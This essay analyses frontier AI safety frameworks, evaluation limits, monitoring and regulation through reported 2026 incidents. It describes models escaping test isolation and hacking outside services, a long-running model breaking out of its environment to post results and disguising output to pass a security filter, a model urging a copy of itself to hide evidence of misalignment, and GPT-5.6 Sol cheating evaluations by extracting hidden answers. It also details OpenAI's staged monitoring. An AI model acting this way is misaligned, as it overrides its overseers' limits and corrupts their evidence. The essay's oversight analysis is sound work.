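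Propensity, or what a model tends to do, is harder to test than ability, partly because testers can't push as hard. To find out whether a model can do something, they can remove its refusals, give it better tools and let it try a hundred times, and any success shows that it can. Pushing a model toward deception in the same way shows only that it can be made to deceive. To learn what it does normally, testers have to recreate normal conditions, including all the rare situations it will eventually meet.

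The numbers are also much less favorable. If a model behaves well in all of 10,000 test scenarios, the same calculation as before shows that it could misbehave in up to 3 in 10,000 real tasks. At a million tasks a day, that is up to 300 a day. Most would probably be harmless, but a single act of sabotage inside an AI company might be enough to cause serious harm. If the model also recognizes 90 percent of the scenarios as tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 1,000 are informative, and the possible rate rises to 3 in 1,000.

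A company's own training can make this evidence still less reliable. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but she points out that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on them. She would like outside researchers to investigate specific questions about risk, as scientists do, and to publish as much of the evidence as possible. She considers checking a company's own claims less useful while those claims are too vague to prove or disprove.

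### METR's review of Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's August 2026 report contains what may be the most detailed public argument of this kind. It starts with a claim about ability, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It then makes claims about propensity, including that the models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behavior generally and that Anthropic hasn't noticed. Anthropic then argues that safeguards would probably stop much of the remaining harm. Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment.

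The claim about unnoticed misalignment rests on four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behavior, a review of how these models were trained, and the alignment assessment. Several fairly weak pieces of evidence can together make a strong case, unless they could all be wrong for the same reason.

Suppose a company has three checks, each of which would miss a badly misaligned model 30 percent of the time. If the misses are independent, all three checks would miss the model only 2.7 percent of the time. If every miss happens because the model recognizes tests and hides its behavior, all three would miss it 30 percent of the time, which is no better than one check alone. Anthropic's supports are not all tests of behavior, so they probably fall somewhere between these two cases.

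Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the argument on behalf of METR that October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

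The review was fairly lightweight, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

The reviewers' finding complicates the move away from arguments about inability. Although Anthropic had assembled evidence about propensity and safeguards, the reviewers were reassured mostly by what the models could not do. Models are quickly losing those limitations. If the reviewers are also right about the methods, Anthropic might continue to assess the risk as low after it has risen.

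### Arguments in place of lists

The same uncertainty affected how Anthropic describes safeguards. Its 2026 policy keeps fixed lists of controls only for current protections. For more capable models, it describes what a developer should have to show and which attackers the argument should cover. For example, a developer might have to argue that using or stealing its model would not make even well-funded groups significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

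An argument can include evidence that nobody foresaw when the policy was written, including evidence that a test has stopped working. But it can be much harder to check. An auditor can confirm that a company has installed a security control, but whether an argument is "strong" depends on the reader. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of what a good assessment is, and would like outside bodies to decide which arguments are adequate. For now, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide this for Anthropic's own models.

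Anthropic also expects the evidence to become less trustworthy. Once AI systems can automate research, they may do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment, so the company recommends that developers of such systems consider whether AI has manipulated key evidence. No test of ability in the current frameworks was designed to account for such manipulation.

### The case for precaution, and its cost

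The best defense of the frameworks is that they can work without exact measurement. A company that can't tell whether a model is over a threshold can treat it as if it were. Anthropic did this with ASL-3, and OpenAI has done it with some of its models. Anthropic later judged the burden reasonable.

Suppose, as a rough example, that safeguards cost $50 million a year and would halve the chance of an attack that does $200 billion of damage. They are worth the money if the yearly chance of the attack without them is more than 1 in 2,000. No test of a model could distinguish that chance from zero, so more precise tests would not change the decision.

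Precaution has drawbacks. Programs that block dangerous biology also block some legitimate questions, so a company that adds safeguards too early obstructs researchers for no benefit. Anthropic also found a political drawback. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act, but "we could not rule it out" turned out to be a weak argument for asking anyone else to do something expensive.

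Precaution does not remove the measurement problem entirely, because the safeguards also need testing. According to the blogger's summary of the August report, Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers had a gap for eleven months before the company noticed. Anthropic had made the cautious decision about the model's ability, but for much of the time that followed, its safeguards were less complete than the company believed.

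Precaution is also much easier when the safeguards are practical and cause little disruption. Anthropic cites a RAND report that concluded that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". At the Critical level, OpenAI's framework calls for a halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. A company can accept an unnecessary classifier, but it will be much less willing to stop development for months because a test was inconclusive. It would want strong evidence before stopping, and the tests that might provide that evidence are the most vulnerable to saturation and to being recognized as tests by the models.

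## Risk before release: training, testing and internal use

To find out whether a model can break into computers, a company has to let it try. During these tests the model usually has tools and fewer safeguards than it would have with customers, and the tests happen long before anyone decides whether to release it. Under the deployment premise, this period is fairly safe because exposure to harm begins at release, so safeguards only need to be ready by then.

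How well this works depends on the harm. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon is dangerous mainly if it reaches a novice who wants to make one, and few such people work at AI companies. Before release, the main risks are that someone steals the model or a rogue employee misuses it. But a model that can attack computers by itself can do damage without a malicious user if it has a network connection and a tendency to overstep its task.

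### Where each company puts its gates

| Stage | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | Safeguards if the model reaches Critical | No deployment safeguards against misuse | A promise to delay if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model |
| Internal use | Safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use of a model with High cybersecurity ability | Review of "high-risk" uses, covering AI research and misalignment | Analysis within 30 days of judging that an internal model, such as one doing large-scale autonomous research, poses significantly greater risks |
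| External release | Safeguards if the model reaches High | Assessment before the first release | Published analysis if the model is significantly more capable than those already analyzed |

OpenAI's framework comes closest to restricting research itself, since its rule for Critical models applies "irrespective of deployment plans." But the range between High and Critical is wide. A model in that range can be trained for months and tested many times while the framework requires little beyond protection of its weights and, for hacking ability, compliance with the rule about large-scale internal use.

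Google's exemption for further development makes sense for misuse by outsiders, because they can't reach the model. Its rules on internal use depend on someone recognizing a use as high-risk. Using a model on the company's security infrastructure clearly qualifies as high-risk, but a hacking test in a closed environment probably doesn't.

The companies expected dangerous abilities to appear before release. In its March 2025 edition, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* noted that the frameworks typically called for evaluations during training as well as before and after deployment. But the companies mostly did not plan for the possibility that an evaluation itself could cause harm.

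### Early warnings

METR had warned about this period in January 2025, in a post called *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. It argued that thieves could steal an unreleased model, staff could misuse it, and the model could pursue goals its developer never intended. Tests run just before release would come too late to prevent any of these.

That April, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, made a longer argument in *AI Behind Closed Doors*. A company might keep its best models for its own research, where they could speed up the development of their successors while outsiders knew little about them. A model with bad tendencies could pass them on to the models it helped build. A small group could also gain a great deal of power without the public noticing.

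Both organizations were reasoning about possible harm, because there was little public evidence of actual harm from unreleased models. They were right about the timing, as the best-known incident of summer 2026 showed. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) pointed out that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the incident, because it arose much earlier in development.

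### The breaches of June and July 2026

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reported that the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". A three-month delay would matter much more after a serious breach, because the victim can't look for damage or fix the vulnerability until it learns of the breach.

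The Hugging Face incident followed in July, when OpenAI was internally testing models' hacking ability in an environment meant to be isolated. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the models got around the isolation and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that the models also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

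The fullest chronology comes from a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). An internal service became unstable and stopped on July 4, and OpenAI began treating the problem as a security incident the next day. The company investigated with the security firm CrowdStrike, while METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, published their own reports. OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

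It is unclear whether any part of OpenAI's framework could have prevented the breach. The model that did most of the damage was a research model about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High in cybersecurity. If the research model's abilities were also similar, it would not have reached Critical, so the requirement for safeguards during development would not have applied. OpenAI also had no plans to release it, so the framework's pre-release tests might never have been required. The framework does cover some agents that only staff use, but mainly those that substantially advance what AI can do.

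The test also had reduced safeguards, because refusals and filters would have hidden some of the model's capabilities. The framework's method of measuring danger therefore made the test itself more dangerous and left isolation as almost the only protection.

There was no monitoring to make up for this. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated it. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It was reasonable to expect harm there, but the harm happened elsewhere.

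After retrospective testing, OpenAI believes that the safeguards it used in its products at the time would have prevented the incident. This is fairly direct evidence against the premise, because the company needed those safeguards during research but had reserved them for customers.

Anthropic's four cases of Claude models reaching real systems during supposed simulations suggest that isolating a test is difficult even for companies that specialize in AI safety, though one company's mistakes are weak evidence about the whole industry.

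### Astra and the first pause

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity ability in Astra, a model that was not involved in the Hugging Face breach. It had reached that conclusion the night before. OpenAI paused internal Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and started monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation. It also planned to recommend security controls to outside organizations that would run the riskier tests.

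The Critical gate worked here much as OpenAI had designed it. The company acted on a suspicion, before any release, and the restrictions affected its own researchers. On September 1, after more tests, it concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI said its safeguards had to address both malicious users and unauthorized actions by the model, and that the second danger applied to internal development as well as external deployment.

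The pause that OpenAI disclosed on August 18 was partial. Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each kind of work separately. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued afterward, but the largest planned run stayed on hold until August 28.

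OpenAI used the time to tighten isolation and expand its monitoring, which now works in stages:

1. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token it generates.
2. If they find something suspicious, more capable automated systems examine the model's reasoning and actions.
3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring picking up a problem, and a likely breach of a critical security boundary goes to its safety, security and research teams.
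4. The teams should pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

OpenAI requires this monitoring for reinforcement learning and for evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as Sol. It estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference being monitored. If a training run uses 60 percent of its compute to generate the model's attempts at tasks and the rest to update the weights, monitoring adds about 12 percent to the total. The added expense is substantial but affordable for a company that can pay for such a run.

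OpenAI also built a test based on the July incident. It gave models the hardest tasks from the same hacking evaluation and checked whether they attacked the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the tasks. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but the test covers a failure that OpenAI already knew about when it trained Astra. A model may also recognize that it is being tested, which would make its good behavior weaker evidence.

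### The second pause

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that a research model had used a configuration error in September to gain limited access to the internet. According to 日本時事新聞, an agent working on a training task sent questions to an outside chatbot on September 20. OpenAI's new monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, a person started reviewing the case three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the work after two and a half hours. It then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

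Detection was much better than in July, but the response was slower than OpenAI's August standard seems to require, unless staff initially had reason to think the alert was harmless. In November, OpenAI introduced a central system called Control Room, which stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. It works even if researchers haven't built a stop function into their own programs. That would help a lot if most of the delay in September came from the process of stopping the work, but much less if people were still deciding what to do.

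According to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, OpenAI barred internet access in frontier training before training resumed. The rule is simple, and an auditor could check it. Because it doesn't depend on a threshold, a model that has not yet reached High gets the same isolation as one that may be Critical. This protects the company if it has underestimated a model again.

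### Safety cases for training

On September 28, during the second pause, OpenAI published its proposal for safety documentation in frontier reinforcement learning. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that the arguments can soon be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that developers explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. It defined deployment as releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks, so using a model for work inside the company would count.

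OpenAI's guidelines, as summarized by 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, require documentation of how training discourages bad behavior, how the company contains the model, and how it monitors the run. Someone from another team then looks for holes in the argument and independently assesses the risk in a "dissent report", which the training team has to answer. Senior reviewers, including the safety lead and the chief scientist, each have a veto. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. OpenAI is also supposed to have a plan for pausing all affected runs if a new problem undermines the safety case.

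The veto is stronger than anything in the Preparedness Framework, under which OpenAI's leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. But everyone with a veto works for the company. The guidelines would give internal oversight bodies access to the documents and let auditors see enough to check them, which would make it harder to approve a weak argument quietly. The guidelines also call for telling affected outsiders about an incident as soon as possible, which did not happen with the Medicare portal.

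A safety case for training is harder to write than one for release, because the model it concerns does not exist yet. Suppose a model scores 30 on a hacking test where 60 indicates danger, and a 40-day training run will add one point a day. By this measure, the model is safe at the start and dangerous from day 30, so a safety case based only on the starting model would not cover the last ten days. The company could promise to stop at a score of 50, on day 20, and continue only after a new review, leaving a ten-point margin. OpenAI's guidelines allow for this, since they apply to continuing a run as well as starting one. The margin disappears if ability jumps instead of rising steadily.

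### Safeguards for each stage

In November, OpenAI described its protections for three stages of a model's life. A model has to pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next. 日本時事新聞 explains how the protections differ:

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment without the internet | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | The internet, staff messages, source code and company infrastructure | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
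| External deployment | A wide range of users, tasks and environments | Alignment, classifiers and investigations after the fact |

OpenAI relies on isolation during research because it does not think alignment training alone can prevent harm yet. A model in training may also not have finished its safety training, and it takes huge numbers of actions that no person reviews individually. The company has its strongest models attack the isolation to find weaknesses.

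Isolation stops being practical once staff want the model's help with their own work. OpenAI calls the move out of isolation a major change in risk, because a mistake by the model can then directly affect the systems the company uses to build and run its AI. OpenAI learned some of this when it found that a long-running model had taken misaligned actions in internal use. Before a model leaves the isolated environment, it now has to pass tests of its alignment and of how easily people can monitor it. Some of these tests replay records of real programming work to see how the model would have behaved. OpenAI also applies the same classifiers against hacking and biological misuse to internal use as it does to customers' use.

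This describes risk much better than an approach that makes everything depend on the release date. It identifies three points at which more people or systems are exposed to a model, and it adjusts the protections to suit each. It also fits the evidence of 2026, since the July and September incidents both happened in research and neither involved a customer.

OpenAI has put all this in blog posts, which is a weakness because the company can change practices described in a post more easily than a published framework, and outsiders have less to hold it to. OpenAI had promised a revision of the Preparedness Framework, and in September it was working on a framework to codify its safety cases. The revision seems not to have appeared. OpenAI's *Safety* news page showed nine recent posts in November, including one on Control Room and an updated guide to model behavior, but neither of these documents.

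### Between testing and release

Many models now reach some outsiders well before they reach everyone. For Astra, OpenAI planned to offer advanced hacking abilities first to a small group of testers, then to approved defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue. Ordinary users would get the model with more restrictions. Anthropic similarly offers Fable to everyone and Mythos only to organizations that apply.

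Restricted release is a sensible way to learn about a model while few people can misuse it. It also gives defenders a head start, letting them look for flaws in their own software before attackers get similar tools. But the approved users typically get a more dangerous version of the model, so safety depends heavily on who they are and how well they protect their accounts.

Suppose each approved organization has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of seriously misusing the model or losing control of its account. With 500 organizations, the chance of at least one doing so is about 5 percent a year. With 10,000 organizations, it is 63 percent. A company could reach that number gradually, by approving one reasonable application after another, without ever making a decision that looks like a release. A limit on the number of organizations, or a new assessment whenever the number doubles, would prevent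 that. None of the three major frameworks seems to include either.

Vetting also does little to prevent a model's own unauthorized actions. Approved defenders are likely to connect the model to real networks and important software, where such actions could do more damage than in an ordinary chat. OpenAI's answer is to monitor Astra for misaligned behavior, both internally and in its products, and to stop activity that may be unauthorized.

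### What the law covers before release

The EU's AI Act does not apply to "research, testing or development activity" before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. The Next Web reported in October, in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026), that the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the exemption puts such testing beyond the law's reach. Reuters reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

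OpenAI's research model looks like a strong case for the exemption, because the company never planned to release it. One counterargument is that the exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, and the model did reach real systems. But the Act's definition of such testing concerns deliberate trials outside a laboratory, which doesn't fit an accident very well. Another counterargument is that it would be odd for a company that planned a careful real-world trial to have more duties than one whose closed test reached real systems by accident.

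The other counterargument seems more promising. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, everything a company develops from one large pretraining run counts as the same model. If the research model came from the same run as a product already on sale, the Commission could argue that OpenAI was testing a version of a model already on the market. Even if the exemption applies, the Act requires exempt research to comply with other EU law, so a company could still face claims under computer misuse or data protection rules.

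California's SB 53 deals with internal use more directly. A large developer has to explain in its framework how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It has to review its safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". It also has to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. OpenAI meets the statute through its Frontier Governance Framework, which covers some internal deployments.

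The statute also has gaps. Its definition of deployment excludes giving a model to outsiders primarily to develop or evaluate it, so a trusted-tester program may not count. Developers must report critical safety incidents, but a loss of control qualifies only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to subvert the developer's controls can also qualify, if it happens outside a test designed to elicit such behavior and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which injured nobody, might not meet either definition.

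### The case against gating research

A gate on research would also stop safety research. Researchers need capable models to study how such models misbehave and to test for dangerous abilities. If a company had to prove a model safe before running it, it could never gather the evidence. After the July incident, OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into its new secure environments first, which is a good way to limit the disruption to that work but does not eliminate it.

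OpenAI reports that the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI argues that a company that accepts such delays alone may fall behind less careful competitors. It wants developers to adopt common thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. The argument has some merit, but OpenAI has a strong interest in not stopping. It paused twice in 2026 without any such agreement and still released Astra that September.

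These objections are stronger against stopping research than against containing it. With isolation and monitoring, a company can keep training and testing while limiting the damage a mistake can do. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) notes that risks now emerge during development and have outpaced several of the practices used to manage them. AISI wants to work with developers on best practices that could later become formal standards, and does not propose mandatory rules.

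Outsiders also need a way to check whether the containment works. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a company's systems, staff and documents. They would examine at least how the company monitors its internal agents, what those agents are allowed to do, and how well aligned the models are. They would publish detailed reports at least quarterly. This suits the problem better than testing a model from outside, because the same model can be fairly safe in one company's research environment and dangerous in another's.

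Restricting internal use would be less disruptive than restricting training. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer register each checkpoint with an auditor and then wait a fixed number of days before using it for anything except safety tests. The wait would start at 10 days and might eventually rise to 90. Training could continue during the wait. Blocking it too would give developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing.

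The drawback would depend mostly on the length of the wait. If effective compute rises ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example, a 10-day wait leaves staff using models with about 6 percent less effective compute than the newest ones. With a 90-day wait, the newest models would have 1.7 times as much effective compute as the ones staff use, which a company in a close race would notice. The short wait seems well worthwhile, since it would give testers time to find obvious problems before a model gets access to the company's code and messages. It would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, though, because that happened during a safety test.

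## Long-running agents and large numbers of them

The deployment premise also covers the months after a release. It holds only if the company can limit what its model does, watch how people use it, and withdraw it when something goes wrong.

A chatbot fits this picture fairly well. A user sends a request, the model answers, and the user usually reads the answer before acting on it. Software can check each exchange separately. An agent may have access to someone's email and bank account, take thousands of actions toward one goal, and finish before anyone looks at what it did.

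Ordinary consumers now have such agents. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reported that on December 2 OpenAI opened Dots, its always-on agents, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. Meta has a competing agent, Muse. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

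Suppose 10 million agents each take 50 actions a day, or 500 million in total. A failure that occurs once in 100 million actions would happen about five times a day, and testers would be very unlikely to see it before release.

### How much work an agent can take on

The usual measure of how long a task an AI agent can complete is METR's time horizon, which rates tasks by how long they take people. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks, runs a model on each task six times, and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a model with a ten-hour horizon may need only a few hours for a task that takes a person ten.

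In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic scaffold. For instance, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
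| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement, so a company could not use them to decide how long to leave an agent unsupervised. The cheating is more informative, because an agent that exploits a flaw in a test may also exploit one in a customer's systems.

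The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the figures, allowing for more uncertainty about how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but including people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28 to 47 percent. Equal percentage increases in the horizon also don't represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

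Kinniment and colleagues' November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some abilities were still improving exponentially but that models remained weaker at work requiring judgment. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. This is a safety concern because an agent may be able to work for a long time but lack the judgment to notice that it has gone off course.

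In practice, people gave agents much less freedom than these figures suggest, at least in early 2026. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long Claude Code, its programming agent, worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one stretch of work in a thousand exceeded, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

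The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggested to Anthropic that growing trust and product improvements contributed to it, along with better models. Anthropic concluded that models could handle more autonomy than users gave them. If so, the risk from a model can rise for months after its release because people get used to letting it work alone, even though a test of its abilities would give the same result throughout.

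### How small error rates add up

Suppose an agent makes one serious error in every 10,000 actions, such as deleting the wrong records or sending a confidential file to a stranger. If *p* is the chance of an error on each action and *n* is the number of actions, the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For the same model, that chance is 0.2 percent in a session of 20 actions and 63 percent in a task of 10,000 actions.

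Monitoring can change this a lot. The table shows the chance that at least one serious error gets past a monitor that stops a given share of such errors before they do damage.

| Share of errors stopped | 20 actions | 1,000 actions | 10,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 90 percent | 0.02% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 99 percent | 0.002% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

To make the longest task as safe as the unmonitored 20-action session, the monitor would have to stop about 99.8 percent of errors.

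The formula assumes that errors are independent, meaning that one error makes another no more or less likely. Real errors probably cluster. METR found that on tasks of roughly GPT-5's time horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If serious errors came in groups of ten at the same average rate, only about 10 percent of the long tasks would go wrong, but each of those would contain at least ten serious errors.

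The error rate can also rise during a task. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long stretches of work. If the error rate doubled halfway through the 10,000 actions, the chance of at least one error would be 78 percent instead of 63.

False alarms are the main drawback of monitoring. A monitor that wrongly flags one action in 1,000 would interrupt a task of 10,000 actions about ten times, while the agent would make only one serious error on average. A user who has approved ten harmless actions may well approve the next flagged one without reading it.

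Many errors can also be repaired. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of the actions in its sample were irreversible, which would be 80 actions in a task of 10,000. If errors are no more common among those 80 than elsewhere, the chance of an irreversible serious error is about 0.8 percent. This is much lower than 63 percent, but it is the whole risk only if somebody notices and repairs every other error in time.

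### Who is watching

Anthropic's figures come from nearly a million actions by agents that outside developers had built on its models. About 80 percent of the actions came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73 percent appeared to have a person involved in some way. These are estimates by Claude, which did not have access to everything the developers had built. Software engineering made up nearly half of the sample, and programmers can often undo a change to a file. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which is the sort of thing a personal agent does.

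People supervised difficult work less closely. A person appeared to be involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but 67 percent on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. In Claude Code, new users let the agent act without approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent.

The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in. That may work well for a programmer at a screen, but it would work much less well for someone whose agent is answering email overnight.

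The companies' own monitoring is also incomplete. Anthropic can follow a whole session in Claude Code, but it cannot reliably tell which requests from another company's agent belong to the same task. It can therefore check individual actions and still miss their purpose.

Requiring approval only for irreversible actions would make supervision more practical. At 50 actions a day, with 0.8 percent irreversible, a user would get a request about every two and a half days. Personal agents probably take more irreversible actions than programming agents do, but even one request a day would be manageable. Building software that reliably recognizes irreversible actions, including those made up of several harmless-looking steps, is the difficult part.

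### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the company's first limited internal use of a model designed to work by itself for very long periods. The model had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. During this internal use, it behaved in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not captured.

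Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction and returned to the user, but this one often kept trying. In one case, OpenAI had told it to share its results only inside the company, but the public benchmark it was working on had instructions to post results openly. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment, then posted the results. In another case, a security filter blocked the model, so it disguised what it was sending to get past the filter.

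Each step in such a sequence can look acceptable by itself. OpenAI's many controls on individual actions could not track what the whole sequence was working toward. The company paused access to the model and built new tests from the failures it had seen. It also trained the model to remember instructions for longer and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. A new monitor follows the whole task and can pause it, and the user then decides whether the model should continue.

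OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access. As of July 20, it had seen no serious circumvention for several weeks.

This is good evidence that the changes helped, but weaker evidence about new kinds of failure, because the replays covered problems that OpenAI had already studied. The replays also did not reproduce the original situations exactly. One of the missed actions was a command to stop every program the model had permission to stop on its machine. The command had no effect because it timed out, so the "low-severity" label partly reflects luck.

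### Use as part of the test

OpenAI thinks the episode supports what it calls iterative deployment. In its view, because no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, a company should start with a few closely monitored users, pause when problems appear, and use those problems to improve its tests before giving more people access.

The obvious objection is that this tests the model while people are using it. The frameworks mostly assume that a company assesses a model before deciding whether to deploy it. If the company learns about dangerous behavior by deploying the model, the first users and anyone their agents affect face risks that nobody has measured. OpenAI's staff at least knew they were using an experimental model, but the people who ran the public benchmark had not agreed to take part.

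The objection is strong for harms that a company cannot undo, but applying it to every harm would be unreasonable. A realistic test of a long-running agent has to give it real work, real tools and plenty of time, so a late test often differs little from an early deployment, and the important question is how quickly the company expands access.

Suppose staff give an agent 1,000 long tasks and see no serious failure. The true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 1,000. If the company next allows 10,000 tasks, it should expect at most about 30 failures, and it can stop after the first. If it goes straight to a million tasks, it could have as many as 3,000 failures, many of them under way before anyone recognizes the pattern. OpenAI's argument therefore works best when access grows in small steps, with enough time between them to notice problems. The frameworks seem to let the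 companies decide how large those steps are.

To catch a failure, monitoring also has to cover the model involved. The Hugging Face breach that same month involved a research model that OpenAI was not monitoring.

In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR was somewhat reassured that the model's cheating and concealment were obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. If later models showed much less bad behavior, METR could become more worried, since training might have taught them to evade the monitoring. A company that trains a model on its past failures and then sees fewer of them cannot easily tell whether the model behaves better or has learned to avoid detection. METR thought that finding out would require deep access to the company's internal systems, which a traditional pre-release evaluation does not provide.

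### Risks that belong to no single model

Some failures arise from how agents affect one another. The incidents OpenAI shared with METR included attempts by a model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. Testing one copy alone could not have shown whether the other would comply.

Large numbers of agents can also fail together. The earlier estimate of five failures a day assumed that 10 million agents fail independently. If they all use the same model, a single misleading web page could fool every copy that reads it. The company might see no failures for months and then hundreds of thousands in an hour, which its staff would find much harder to handle than the same number spread over many years.

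Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, go further. They argue that artificial general intelligence, which they define as a system able to do any task that people routinely do, might first appear in a network of agents that each fall short of it. They work at Google DeepMind, and they think that most safety research has wrongly concentrated on a single powerful system. Their argument has roughly four premises:

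1. Agents have uneven skills, so one can often do what another can't.
2. Cheap, specialized agents are good enough for most jobs, so businesses will keep using many different kinds.
3. Shared communication standards let agents find one another and delegate work.
4. A group that sends each piece of work to the most suitable agent can do things that none of its members can do alone.
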